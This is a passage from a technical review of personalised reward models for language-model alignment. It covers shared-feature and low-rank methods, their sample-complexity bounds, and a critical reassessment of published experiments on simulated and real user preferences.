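$$c\,C_u\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{k\,\kappa^2\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{nN}+\frac{k+\log(N/\delta)}{n}}$$

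for every user at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. $\mathcal N$ and $\kappa$ are the same as in the guarantee for groups, and $c$ is again a constant. The number $C_u$ depends on how well the training data covers the responses that the target model would write.

The first term under the square root is the error in the features. Its denominator contains the total number of comparisons, $nN$, because everyone's choices help to estimate the features. The second term is the error in the user's weights, which depends on that user's own $n$ comparisons.

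Theorem 3.2 gives almost the same bound for an unseen user who makes $n$ comparisons, provided that user's reward is also a weighted sum of the learned features. The only change is that $\log(N/\delta)$ becomes $\log(1/\delta)$, because the bound has to hold for one person instead of $N$ people at once.

The two sources of error don't separate quite as neatly as the formula suggests. For linear features, $\log\mathcal N$ is of order $dk+Nk$, up to a logarithmic factor, because $\mathcal N$ counts the possible settings of everyone's weights as well as the possible features. The first term is then of order

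$$\frac{k(dk+Nk)}{nN}=\frac{dk^2}{nN}+\frac{k^2}{n}.$$

Recruiting users shrinks the first part but not the second.

### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees assume realisability, which means that every user's true reward is a weighted sum of the same $k$ features, for some feature function in the set the developer searches. If a user enjoys humour and no combination of the features tracks it, the model will miss that part of the reward however many comparisons people make.

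Users must also be diverse. Park and colleagues place the users' weight vectors side by side in a $k\times N$ matrix and require its $k$th largest squared singular value to be at least of order $N/k$. This means that for any direction in the space of weights, the average squared weight that users place on it must be at least of order $1/k$. If every weight vector has length 1, the averages for $k$ perpendicular directions add up to 1, so no direction can have much less than an equal share.

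The extra factor of $k$ in the bound comes from this condition. When each direction carries only about $1/k$ of the squared weight, an error in one feature changes rewards only slightly, so a fit can predict rewards well while its features are $k$ times less accurate.

A feature that few people care about is hard to learn. Suppose ten users in a thousand care about formality and each makes 50 comparisons. The model then has 500 comparisons from which to learn one direction in a 4,096-dimensional embedding. The earlier break-even formula for a small group, $dv/S$ with $v=4$ and $S=1$, suggests that this takes about 16,400 comparisons, or 328 users who care about formality.

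A more technical assumption is that the representation is unique up to a rotation. If two feature functions give nearly the same rewards on average to a diverse set of users, they must nearly agree on every response after one of them is rotated. The rotation is allowed because a developer can't tell from users' choices whether the features are, say, warmth and brevity or their sum and difference. This ambiguity is harmless, since a matching change in the weights leaves every reward the same. Without the assumption, two networks could agree on the training data but differ on new responses, and a new user's weights would be attached to the wrong features. Park and colleagues prove that linear features satisfy the assumption if the embeddings vary in every direction. For a neural network it's a strong condition, because agreement on average has to imply agreement on every response.

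The data also has to cover the responses that the target model would write. $C_u$ compares the reward error on those responses with the error on the training comparisons. If a style of response makes up 1% of the training responses and the target model always uses it, $C_u$ can be as high as 10, and the user then needs 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. If the style never appears in the training responses, there may be no guarantee. Covering the target model's responses is enough because the third step is pessimistic. The group algorithm had no such step, so its guarantee required data covering the responses of every language model under consideration.

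Finally, the sample must be large enough for the average squared difference in features to be within 10% of its true value, for all feature functions at once. For linear features this takes on the order of $d$ comparisons, again ignoring logarithms. The algorithm checks each user's reward gaps on that user's own comparisons, so the requirement seems to apply to each user separately. If it does, 50 comparisons per user are far too few for the theorem to apply with a 4,096-dimensional embedding.

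### Counting the unknowns

Take $d=4{,}096$, $k=8$, $N=1{,}000$ and $n=50$, so that there are 50,000 comparisons altogether. Separate models have $Nd=4{,}096{,}000$ weights, or 82 for every comparison. The shared model has

$$dk+Nk=32{,}768+8{,}000=40{,}768,$$

which is about 0.8 per comparison. Sharing features cuts the number of unknowns by a factor of 100.

The factor of 100 is not a prediction about error. The bound multiplies the number of unknowns by $k$ for shared features, which reduces the advantage to about 12, and taking the square root leaves about 3.5. The bound is far too loose to use at this size. With rewards between −1 and 1, $c$ and $C_u$ set to 1 and the logarithms left out, the bound is about 230, although the maximum possible loss is 2.

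The approximation behind the break-even calculation, in which each unknown adds about $v/(nN)$ to the average user's squared error, estimates the likely error better. With $v=4$, the shared model's error is about $4dk/(nN)$ from the features plus $4k/n$ from the weights. The pooled model's error is about $4d/(nN)+T$.

| Users | Comparisons each | Error from features | Error from weights | Shared, total | Pooled, $T=0.25$ | Pooled, $T=1$ |
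|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 2.62 | 0.64 | 3.26 | 0.58 | 1.33 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 1.03 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 1.01 |

In the first row, the same approximation gives separate models an error of 328, far higher than the shared model's. The pooled model is still better than the shared one, even if people disagree strongly. With 10,000 users, the shared model does better than the pooled one at $T=1$ but not at $T=0.25$.

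The second and third rows both total 500,000 comparisons, so they have the same error from the features. Collecting 500 comparisons from each of 1,000 people instead of 50 from each of 10,000 makes the error from the weights ten times smaller.

These figures assume that eight features capture all the differences between users and that the fit has no penalty on large weights. They are least reliable in the first row, where there is barely more than one comparison per unknown and an unpenalised fit may have no finite solution.

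### What other people's data can't replace

However many users join, the error from a person's own weights remains. Theorem 3.3 shows that this isn't a weakness of the algorithm. Suppose $k$ is greater than six and the coverage number, measured on the user's own comparisons, is at most $\Lambda$, where $\Lambda\ge 2$. Once $n$ exceeds a constant times $k\Lambda^2$, there are features for which any method loses at least of order

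$$\Lambda\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

in the worst case. The number of users doesn't appear in the formula.

Other people's answers can show the developer what formality is, but even perfect knowledge of the features wouldn't show whether a particular user likes formality. That has to come from the user's own answers, and with 50 comparisons spread over eight features, a user answers only about six on each. Someone who prefers formal replies 60% of the time has a 46% chance of picking the formal reply in three or fewer of six comparisons.

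For linear features and a very large number of users, the upper bound is of order $k/\sqrt n$ and the lower bound is of order $\sqrt{k/n}$. They differ by a factor of $\sqrt k$. With eight features, this factor is 2.8, and the upper bound takes eight times as many comparisons to reach the same value as the lower bound. Park and colleagues leave closing this gap to future work. The gap comes from the $k^2/n$ part of the features term, so it may reflect the method of proof more than the difficulty of the problem.

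The lower bound applies to the worst case over users' weights. It doesn't rule out doing better when the developer has good reason to expect some weights more than others, for instance because most users are close to the average.

### Faster rates when the best response has a clear lead

The guarantees so far hold even when a user likes some responses almost equally. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) obtains much faster rates by assuming that, for every user and prompt, the best response beats all others by at least a fixed margin $\Delta$.

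To see why a margin matters, suppose the estimated gap in a user's reward between two responses has a normally distributed error with variance $4/n$. The system gives the user the response with the higher estimated reward. The expected loss is the size of the true gap times the probability that the estimate has the wrong sign.

| Comparisons | Loss if the gap is 1 | Loss for the worst possible gap |
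|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.159 | 0.170 |
| 16 | 0.023 | 0.085 |
| 64 | 0.00003 | 0.042 |

With a fixed gap, the loss falls exponentially, because the system makes no mistakes once the error is smaller than the gap. In the last column, the gap shrinks as the data grows, so some pair of responses is always hard to tell apart, and choosing the worse one still adds to the loss. That loss falls only as $1/\sqrt n$, the rate in Park and colleagues' bounds.

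Kang uses the same shared-feature model with a fixed, finite set of users. Users may choose among more than two responses at a time. The system learns online. In each round, a random user sends a prompt, the current language model writes some responses, and the user picks one. The system then refits the features and everyone's weights by maximum likelihood. It is greedy, meaning it never shows a response purely to learn from the user's reaction. Regret is the reward users would lose if the system always gave them the response it currently scores highest.

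The result depends on how diverse users are in the features they care about. Let $g(x,y)$ be the difference between some candidate features and the true ones, so using the candidate changes user $u$'s reward by $w_u^\top g(x,y)$. Kang considers candidates that have almost exactly the right user weights but would still give some users a worse response. The users are diverse enough if, for all such candidates, the average of $(w_u^\top g)^2$ over users, prompts and responses stays above some positive number. Any mistake in the features that matters for somebody's best response then visibly affects users' choices. Having user weights that span all $k$ dimensions is sufficient but not necessary.

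Kang's theorems compare what happens with and without this diversity.

- With it, the greedy system's total expected regret stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs.
- Without it, worst-case regret after $t$ rounds grows at least as fast as $\log t$. This applies to every learner that keeps the probability of each response within a fixed factor of its probability under the starting model.
- With a fixed dataset of $M$ comparisons between the starting model's responses, expected regret is at most a constant times $e^{-aM}$ for some positive $a$. Reaching an error of $\epsilon$ therefore takes of order $\log(1/\epsilon)$ comparisons, against $1/\epsilon^2$ in Park and colleagues' bounds.

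Suppose the two true features are brevity and formality, and nobody in the training data cares about formality. The model can learn brevity from the training users' choices, but its second feature could measure anything, because every training user's weight on it is zero. These users lose nothing, since formality never changes which response is best for them.

A new user might instead have a weight of 0.5 on brevity and 1 on formality. Given two equally brief replies that differ by one unit of formality, this user picks the more formal one 73% of the time. If the learned features don't track formality, no weights on them can predict this preference, and more comparisons from the user won't help until the developer retrains the features. Park and colleagues' diversity condition rules out this case in their guarantee for new users. Kang's theorems don't cover it, because they measure regret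 on the same users who supply the data.

For those users, the diversity condition may be automatic. Kang's theorem about fixed datasets doesn't assume it. The proof uses only the margin and some continuity and compactness conditions to show that any reward model that lowers users' reward by a given amount must also fit their choices worse by some minimum amount. Another of Kang's theorems proves that this property is equivalent to diversity, so diversity holds whenever the paper's other assumptions do, and the logarithmic lower bound would apply to no case at all. Intuitively, a fixed set of users keeps answering questions forever, so a mistake that affects someone's best response eventually shows up in that person's choices. Diversity still affects how soon this happens, and it still matters for new users.

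The margin is also a demanding assumption for language. If a language model can write two versions of the best response that differ by a comma, one of them has to be worse by at least $\Delta$. Kang reasonably suggests treating differences that people can't perceive as no difference, but the developer then has to merge near-identical responses, and small differences that people can perceive remain a problem.

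A fixed limit on regret shows that learning eventually finishes, but the limit can be too high to show that it finishes soon. For example, with pairs of responses, rewards between −1 and 1, a moderate setting for how strongly the language model follows the estimated rewards, and a minimum loss in fit of 0.1, the formula gives a limit equivalent to hundreds of millions of rounds of mistakes.

Kang's simulations look much better than that. They used ten artificial users and ten shared features, with one run of 400,000 rounds for each of three language model settings. Nearly all the regret came early. In one run, regret reached 37,805 and the last mistake was in round 102,781. In another, regret rose from 40,630 to 40,902 over the second half, with a mistake as late as round 379,720.

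However, the simulations don't test whether sharing helps. Each prompt and response was a list of five numbers, so a user's reward function had only 25 weights, and each user made about 40,000 comparisons. Separate models would probably have learned it just as well. All three runs used the same diverse set of users, with no other set for comparison. One of the two responses in each round was chosen uniformly at random, which gave the system some exploration automatically.

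### Sharing inside the network

Limiting the personal part of the model to a few weights on a final list of features leaves little to fit for each user, but it requires realisability. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead lets users differ inside the network. Its method, P-ShareLoRA, builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models by training relatively few parameters. LoRA freezes a $d_1\times d_2$ weight matrix and adds the product $BW$ of two thin, trainable matrices, where $B$ has $k$ columns and $W$ has $k$ rows.

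With ordinary LoRA, each user would have their own $B$ and $W$. P-ShareLoRA gives everyone the same $B$ and each user a personal $W_u$. Putting all the users' changes side by side gives

$$[\,BW_1,\;BW_2,\;\ldots,\;BW_N\,]=B\,[\,W_1,\;W_2,\;\ldots,\;W_N\,],$$

a wide matrix of rank at most $k$. The low-rank structure therefore applies to the stacked parameters of all the reward models, and the reward itself doesn't have to be a weighted sum of shared features.

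This flexibility means estimating more unknowns. The table lists how many there are for one $4{,}096\times4{,}096$ matrix with $k=8$ and 1,000 users, next to the number for the linear shared-feature model.

| Model | Personal weights per user | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix for each user | 16.8 million | 16.8 billion |
| Separate LoRA for each user | 65,536 | 65.5 million |
| P-ShareLoRA | 32,768 | 32.8 million |
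| Linear shared features | 8 | 40,768 |

Sharing $B$ halves the number of unknowns compared with separate LoRA. The reduction can't be much larger for a square matrix, because each user still has a $W_u$ with 32,768 entries. If $d_2=1$, P-ShareLoRA has as many unknowns as the linear shared-feature model.

Liu and colleagues bound the loss for user $u$, again with probability at least $1-\delta$, by

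$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N'/\delta)}{nN\nu}+\frac{kd_2+\log(N/\delta)}{n}+\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{\Sigma}{N}}+b_u}.$$

- $\log\mathcal N'$ is of order $k(d_1+Nd_2)$, up to a logarithmic factor.
- $\nu$ is the $k$th largest squared singular value of the stack of true changes, divided by $N$.
- $\Sigma$ is the sum of the squared singular values beyond the $k$th, so $\Sigma/N$ is the average squared size of what a rank of $k$ leaves out.
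- $b_u$ is the squared size of what it leaves out for user $u$.

The first two terms resemble Park and colleagues' errors in the features and the weights, with $kd_2$ personal weights in place of $k$. The last two are bias, which vanishes if one matrix $B$ suits everyone. The main theoretical advance is that the bound includes the failure of realisability, although it exaggerates that failure. For example, if $\nu=1/8$ and $\Sigma/N=0.01$, the third term is 0.8, which is 80 times the average squared error of the approximation.

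The quantity $\nu$ is large when users' changes are spread well over all $k$ shared directions, which is the diversity that Park and colleagues require. Liu and colleagues instead interpret a large $\nu$ as a sign that users are similar, and conclude that similar users gain more from sharing. But if $d_2=1$ and everyone had identical preferences, $\nu$ would be zero for any $k$ above one, and their bound would be infinite. The bound is lower when users differ a lot along the shared directions and very little outside them. Since the total size of the changes is limited, $\nu$ can be at most of order $1/k$, so this bound includes the same factor of $k$ as Park and colleagues' bound.

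They also state that the number of comparisons needed per user grows as $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable loss beyond the bias, but the square root in their bound implies $1/\epsilon^2$.

The P-ShareLoRA experiments used the same five TL;DR annotators and the same amount of training data as Park and colleagues' test of group models, plus 1,238 validation comparisons from each annotator. They compared P-ShareLoRA with a single LoRA for everyone, a separate LoRA for each annotator, and a version of Park and colleagues' method that shares the first 70% of the network's layers. One version of P-ShareLoRA trained the personal parts from the start. The other two began with pooled training, which lasted for two of the three passes through the data in one version and 0.3 of a pass in the other.

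The two versions that began with pooled training did best. With the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, the version with the short pooled phase correctly predicted 74.65% of choices, against 73.25% for what Liu and colleagues call the state of the art. With the older 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the version with the long pooled phase reached 66.93%, against 66.13%.

These gains of 1.4 and 0.8 percentage points are small. With 6,190 validation comparisons, each accuracy has a standard error of nearly 0.6 points. Testing every method on the same comparisons makes the differences between their accuracies more precise than that, but picking the best of three versions for each model favours P-ShareLoRA. The experiment measured how well the reward models predicted choices, not whether people preferred the responses of a language model trained on them.

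It is also odd to test a method for sharing data on five annotators with thousands of comparisons each, since even the separate models had plenty of training data.

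## Choosing and fitting a shared-feature model

The guarantees for shared features assume that the number of features is known. In practice, a developer has to choose that number, decide how strongly to regularise each user's weights, and collect enough answers from each new user to estimate those weights.

### The fitting procedure

1. Run every prompt and response through a pretrained reward model and save the embeddings. Keeping this model frozen leaves fewer shared weights to fit, which lowers variance, but any preference that the embeddings don't reflect becomes a lasting bias.
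2. Fit the features and the training users' weights together, by maximising the log-likelihood of everyone's comparisons. The error in the features falls as more users join.
3. Choose the number of features. More features lower the bias and raise the variance of each user's weights.
4. Penalise large weights. A stronger penalty lowers variance and adds bias.
5. Freeze the features, so that a new user's few answers can't distort them. Whatever the features miss is now bias for that user.
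6. Fit the new user's weights to their answers by logistic regression. The error in these weights is mostly variance, and it falls only as that user answers more questions.

Once the embeddings are saved, fitting the model takes little compute. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (RBD) uses population weights and each user's departures from them. Fitting eight features for 200 users with this method took about three minutes on an ordinary processor.

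The first step is risky because pooled training does little to teach a reward model what people disagree on. Barreto and colleagues tested this by fitting a new last layer to a pooled reward model's 1,024 features for each new user, using ten answers. This predicted 62.9% of the users' choices, hardly better than the pooled model's 62.6%. A model with 32 features learned from identified raters reached 70.5%. The researchers conclude that features learned without distinguishing between raters can't capture how people differ. But each user's last layer had 1,024 weights fitted to only ten answers, so variance could explain much of the failure.

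In the second step, the developer also decides how much each rater counts. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) averages each rater's loss first, so all raters have equal influence on the features. RBD adds up the loss over all comparisons, which makes better use of the data but gives more influence to raters who made more comparisons.

Freezing the features makes fitting a new user's weights easy as well as safe, because the log-likelihood has no false peaks where a search could get stuck. Barreto and colleagues also tried keeping part of the feature network trainable and fitting it jointly with the new users' weights, as Park and colleagues do. This correctly predicted 52–55% of choices with ten answers per user and 56–57% with 100, still below the pooled model.

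### How many features

To see the effect of the number of features, assume the developer already knows the true features and the population's average weights. Let the total variance between users be 0.25, as before, with half of it along the most important feature, a quarter along the next, an eighth along the third, and so on. A model that lets users differ along $k$ features leaves a bias of $0.25/2^k$. Each of those features adds $v/n$ to the model's variance, with $v=4$.

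| Personal features | Bias | Total error, 50 comparisons | Total error, 200 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.205 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.223 | 0.103 |
| 3 | 0.031 | 0.271 | 0.091 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.336 | 0.096 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.641 | 0.161 |

A feature is worth adding only if the variance between users along it exceeds $v/n$. The best number of features is one with 50 comparisons per user and three with 200. For users with 50 comparisons, eight features are worse than no personalisation.

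A penalty on the weights makes surplus features less harmful. RBD's accuracy on the Community Alignment dataset was about the same with 1, 5, 8, 10 or 20 features, because a penalty limited how far each user could depart from the population. LoRe, which had no such penalty in that test, got worse as the number of features rose. Too few features can also be a problem. Barreto and colleagues simulated users who judged responses on 13 criteria, and the models with 32 or more learned features performed best when the users became more varied. A learned feature may capture only part of a criterion, so a model may need more features than there are criteria.

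The developer chooses the strength of the penalty by trying several values and measuring the accuracy of each on held-out comparisons. The differences can be tiny. In RBD's search over 25 combinations of two penalties, accuracy changed by about 0.1 percentage points from one combination to the next, while changing the random starting values changed it by about 3 points. The researchers therefore started every fit from the same values, so that a good random start would not determine which penalties they chose.

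LoRe instead requires each user's weights to be nonnegative and sum to one, so no weight can exceed one, however few answers the user gives. But a user who dislikes warmth can't have a negative weight on it, so the model needs a second feature for coldness. With only one feature, every user gets the same reward function. In the RBD paper's test on artificial users with conflicting tastes, LoRe predicted 51% of choices with one feature and 89% with two, whereas a model that allowed negative weights reached 89% with one.

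### Six answers from a new user

Suppose the shared features are warmth and brevity, and a new user answers six questions. Whenever two replies differ on a feature, they differ by one unit.

| Choice offered | Times asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| A warmer reply or an equally brief, colder one | 2 | Warmer both times |
| A briefer reply or an equally warm, longer one | 2 | One of each |
| A warmer, longer reply or a colder, briefer one | 2 | One of each |

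Let $a$ be the user's weight on warmth and $b$ the weight on brevity. In the last row, the warmer reply leads by $a-b$. The log-likelihood is

$$2\log\sigma(a)+\log\sigma(b)+\log\sigma(-b)+\log\sigma(a-b)+\log\sigma(b-a).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $\sigma(a-b)=\sigma(b)$, so $b=a/2$. The derivative with respect to $a$ then gives

$$\sigma(a)+\sigma(a/2)=\tfrac{3}{2},$$

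which has the solution $a=1.51$, and so $b=0.76$. The usual standard errors are about 1.4 and 1.3. Six answers suggest that the user likes warmth, but they say very little about how much.

Now subtract a penalty of $\tfrac12(a^2+b^2)$ from the log-likelihood. The two conditions become

$$3-2\sigma(a)-2\sigma(a-b)=a,\qquad 2\sigma(a-b)-2\sigma(b)=b,$$

and the solution is $a=0.54$ and $b=0.13$. To see how stable each fit is, suppose the user had chosen the warmer reply both times in the last row, so that one of the six answers is different.

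| Answers | Penalty | Warmth | Brevity | Chance of choosing the warmer of two equally brief replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 1.51 | 0.76 | 82% |
| Original | Yes | 0.54 | 0.13 | 63% |
| One changed | No | Infinite | 0 | 100% |
| One changed | Yes | 0.98 | −0.29 | 73% |

Without a penalty, one answer raises the weight on warmth from 1.51 to infinity, because the user has now picked the warmer reply every time warmth differed. With the penalty, the weight rises by 0.44. The weight on brevity turns negative because both of the warm replies in the last row were also the longer ones, so the fit attributes part of the preference to length. To separate warmth from length, a developer needs more questions in which only one of them differs.

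This penalty pulls a user's weights towards indifference. If most people like warmth, pulling the weights towards the population average would work better.

### What five systems leave to the user

Barreto and colleagues' reward-feature model is a language model with $k$ outputs in place of a single reward. They train the whole network, so everything is shared except each user's $k$ weights, which can be positive or negative. LoRe, by Bose and colleagues, has the same formula, but its simplest version learns only a matrix that turns frozen embeddings into $k$ features. They also describe versions that use a small neural network instead of the matrix, or that fine-tune earlier layers of the reward model.

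According to Barreto and colleagues, a third system, PReF (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025), also has this architecture. To make training more stable, PReF starts the fit from a singular value decomposition of the data, which finds the main directions along which users' answers vary. It also chooses which questions to ask a new user, but this can reduce the number of answers needed only to a limited extent. Five answers provide information about at most five directions in the space of weights, so with eight features at least three directions depend entirely on the penalty, whichever questions the system asks. Twenty answers can cover all eight directions, but without a penalty the error would still be about $8\times4/20=1.6$ under the earlier approximation, which is better than using the population's average only if users disagree very strongly.

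PAL, from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, describes each user as a mixture of $K$ prototypes, and the user's weights are the proportions of the mixture. In one version, a prototype is an ideal response, and the reward falls with the squared distance from the user's ideal. This can describe someone who likes medium-length answers, whereas a single weight on length would always favour either longer or shorter ones. If a response has length $x$ and the user's ideal is $a$, the reward is

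$$-(x-a)^2=-x^2+2ax-a^2.$$

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels in any comparison. The remaining terms form a shared-feature model with the features $x^2$ and $x$, in which every user has the same weight on $x^2$. In PAL's other version, each prototype is a function of the prompt, so the model can represent a user who wants short answers to factual questions and long ones to personal questions. Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of their formula.

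*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents P-RLHF, which places a list of learned vectors, called a user embedding, in front of the prompt. It trains the language model and the embeddings together with a version of DPO, without fitting a separate reward model. The experiments used ten vectors per user. For the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so each user has 40,960 personal numbers. Each user's embedding is a generic embedding plus a personal offset. A version with fewer personal numbers mixes $K$ shared embeddings, using $K$ weights for each user. New users get the generic embedding.

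| System | Shared | Personal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-feature model | The whole network, with $k$ outputs | $k$ weights of either sign |
| LoRe | $k$ features computed from embeddings | $k$ nonnegative weights that sum to one |
| PReF | $k$ features | $k$ weights, fitted to selected questions |
| PAL | A mapping of responses and $K$ prototypes | $K$ nonnegative weights that sum to one |
| P-RLHF | The language model and a generic embedding | 40,960 numbers, or $K$ weights |

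All five can personalise for users in their training data. The first four can also adapt to a new user from a few answers without changing the shared parts of the model. P-RLHF can use a written description of a new user, but its standard procedure doesn't update the embedding from new comparisons.

### Tests with simulated users

For their main experiments, Barreto and colleagues used the prompts and responses from UltraFeedback, which has 60,829 training comparisons, and replaced the recorded choices with those of artificial users. Each user liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties, such as length or the number of adverbs, and always chose the response with the higher total score across these properties. Sixty such users served as raters and made about 3,200 comparisons each. The researchers then froze the 32 learned features and fitted the weights of 500 new users.

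| Answers from each new user | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

The pooled model predicted 62.6% correctly without any answers from the new users, so personalising from five answers or fewer was worse than not personalising. The break-even point was between five and ten answers, but its exact position is uncertain because the rise of almost 12 points over that range is odd when the other steps are so gradual.

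These users' choices follow a weighted sum of features exactly, with no noise. Those are ideal conditions for the method, so real users would probably need to give more than ten answers. Each rater also made far more comparisons than each participant did in PRISM or Community Alignment, so the features were unusually well estimated.

An alternative to fitting a shared-feature model is to put a user's past choices in the prompt of a capable language model. When Barreto and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten choices each, the models' predictions were close to chance. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The test also used properties like adverb counts, which few people would think to look for.

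The researchers also used each reward model to pick the best of up to 40 responses per prompt. The artificial users preferred the personalised model's pick more often than the pooled model's, and the gap widened as the number of responses grew.

To get closer to human preferences, the researchers also used published reward models as users, eight on UltraFeedback and ten on PersonalLLM. Each in turn served as the new user and supplied 50 answers, while the others served as the raters. The reward-feature model matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. But the researchers had kept only comparisons on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority, so the gain over all comparisons would have been smaller.

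P-RLHF (Li et al.) used a simpler simulation. It took the ten busiest workers in TL;DR, who had 23,299 training comparisons between them, and replaced their choices so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. PAL (Chen et al.) was tested on the same variant of the dataset. The table shows how often each model predicted the simulated choices.

| Model | Seen users | Unseen users | Answers from each unseen user |
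|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% | 0 |
| P-RLHF, personal offsets | 91.0% | 55.3% | 0 |
| P-RLHF, five shared embeddings | 91.1% | 54.6% | 0 |
| PAL, small | 79.5% | 74.7% | 10 |
| PAL, large | 92.8% | 91.6% | 10 |

For users seen in training, the pooled model predicted the majority's choices with 75% accuracy but got the minority's wrong three times out of four. P-RLHF reached 89% accuracy for the majority and 94% for the minority. These users had over 2,300 comparisons each, so a separate model for each user might have done as well.

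Chen and colleagues claim that PAL gains 36 percentage points over P-RLHF for unseen users. However, PAL had ten answers from each of these users, while the P-RLHF figure, reported by Li and colleagues, is for the generic embedding, which uses none. The comparison shows that ten answers are useful, but not that PAL uses them better than another method would.

The adaptation was also very easy, because there were only two kinds of user and a single answer reveals which kind someone is. After that, a program that counts words could predict every choice. Even without any answers, always predicting the longer summary would have been right for 64% of the unseen workers' comparisons in Li and colleagues' evaluation data, a higher accuracy than that of either pooled DPO or P-RLHF.

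### Tests with real choices

PAL's most useful result on real choices comes from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's preferences between generated images. Among models trained on the first version of the data, PAL predicted 70.0% of choices in a clean test set, compared with 68.0% for PickScore, the best earlier model. But Chen and colleagues report that PAL beat the earlier models even with a single prototype, which gives everyone the same reward function, so the improvement came from a better pooled model. They suggest that datasets of this kind contain little disagreement because raters follow strict instructions and a few raters supply most of the data. When they added red or blue filters to the images and simulated two groups with opposite tastes in colour, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a pooled model.

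Li and colleagues trained P-RLHF on PRISM, then had GPT-4o play each participant and compare P-RLHF's responses with those of pooled DPO. P-RLHF's win rates were between 62% and 66% on 76 samples from 20 users. A tie counted as a win for both models, so a win rate above 50% doesn't by itself show that P-RLHF was better. If a quarter of the comparisons were ties and the rest split evenly, both models would have a win rate of 62.5%. Each rate also has a standard error of more than five points. A version without the participants' written profiles scored 51% on the same 20 users and 65% on a larger sample of 70, so the results depended considerably on which users were chosen.

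Bose and colleagues report that LoRe predicts the choices of unseen users better than earlier methods on several datasets, but a bug in the released code casts doubt on those results. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* reports that the code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list, so the rejected ones reached the model with extra brackets and quotation marks that could give them away. Fixing the bug lowered held-out accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than that of the pretrained reward model that supplied the embeddings. The paper cites private correspondence with LoRe's developers that attributes the higher published figures to the bug.

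They then compared LoRe with RBD on corrected data from 200 people in Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs of responses each. Those pairs probably come from about 75 choices, since choosing the best of four responses gives three pairs. The pretrained reward model correctly predicted 64.0% of held-out pairs. With five or more features, LoRe was 3.2 points worse and RBD was 3.0 points better.

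RBD's whole gain came from a better pooled model, as in PAL's test on Pick-a-Pic. Setting every user's personal departure to zero, which leaves only the population's weights, changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Removing the penalty on personal departures made no difference, and neither did looking only at the 37 people with at least 250 pairs. Personal departures didn't help with a single feature either, so having too many features can't be the only explanation.

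The results were no better for unseen users when the researchers fitted the features and population weights to 140 people and then adapted the model to 60 others.

| Pairs from each new user | Population weights | Adapted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Using the new user's answers was never better than ignoring them. On PRISM, with much less data per person, the fitted personal weights again gave no reliable benefit.

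To test whether RBD could have detected personal preferences, the researchers simulated 60 users with different tastes in style, who all judged the same 1,200 responses. Weights fitted to each user predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for a single set of weights for everyone. The researchers also removed any existing preference along one direction of the PRISM embeddings and gave two groups of users opposite preferences along it. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. RBD would therefore have detected a strong difference between people even in PRISM's small samples.

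Both controls are limited because the researchers calculated the planted choices from the embeddings themselves, which guaranteed that the embeddings contained the relevant information. If people in PRISM disagree about something that the pretrained reward model's embeddings don't capture, RBD would find nothing and the controls would still succeed. The researchers accept that their results don't rule out weaker preferences or ones that the model encodes differently. They used only one pretrained reward model, and Barreto and colleagues' approach of training the whole network might find more.

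### Signs of a bad fit

A model whose features only repeat the average preference can still be more accurate than the old pooled model, so the problem is easy to miss. To check for it, the developer can replace everyone's weights with the population average, as RBD does, or predict each user's choices with the weights of another user chosen at random. If accuracy hardly changes, the personal weights add little. In RBD's tests, a user's own weights beat another user's by 40 points for the invented users and by about zero on PRISM and Community Alignment.

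When the weights grow very large, the model fits the training comparisons almost perfectly but does much worse on new ones. LoRe's accuracy on Community Alignment was 99.5% in training and 61% in testing. For a new user, the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1. The weights grow this large when some set of weights reproduces all of a user's answers, which is common when the user has answered few questions. With eight features, if a user answers ten questions at random, there is a 98% chance that some set of weights reproduces every answer. With 20 questions, the chance is 18%. It is higher for people with real preferences, because their answers are more consistent. A penalty on large weights is therefore essential for the first few dozen answers.

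Developers who choose the number of features using only seen users tend to choose too many. In the earlier calculation, three features were best for users with 200 comparisons. With three features, the error for a new user with 20 answers would be 0.63, compared with 0.25 using the population's average weights. A developer can recognise this problem when the model is highly accurate for seen users but less accurate than the pooled model for new ones. To avoid it, the developer should choose the number of features on held-out people, as with the number of groups, using only as many answers from each person as a real new user will give.

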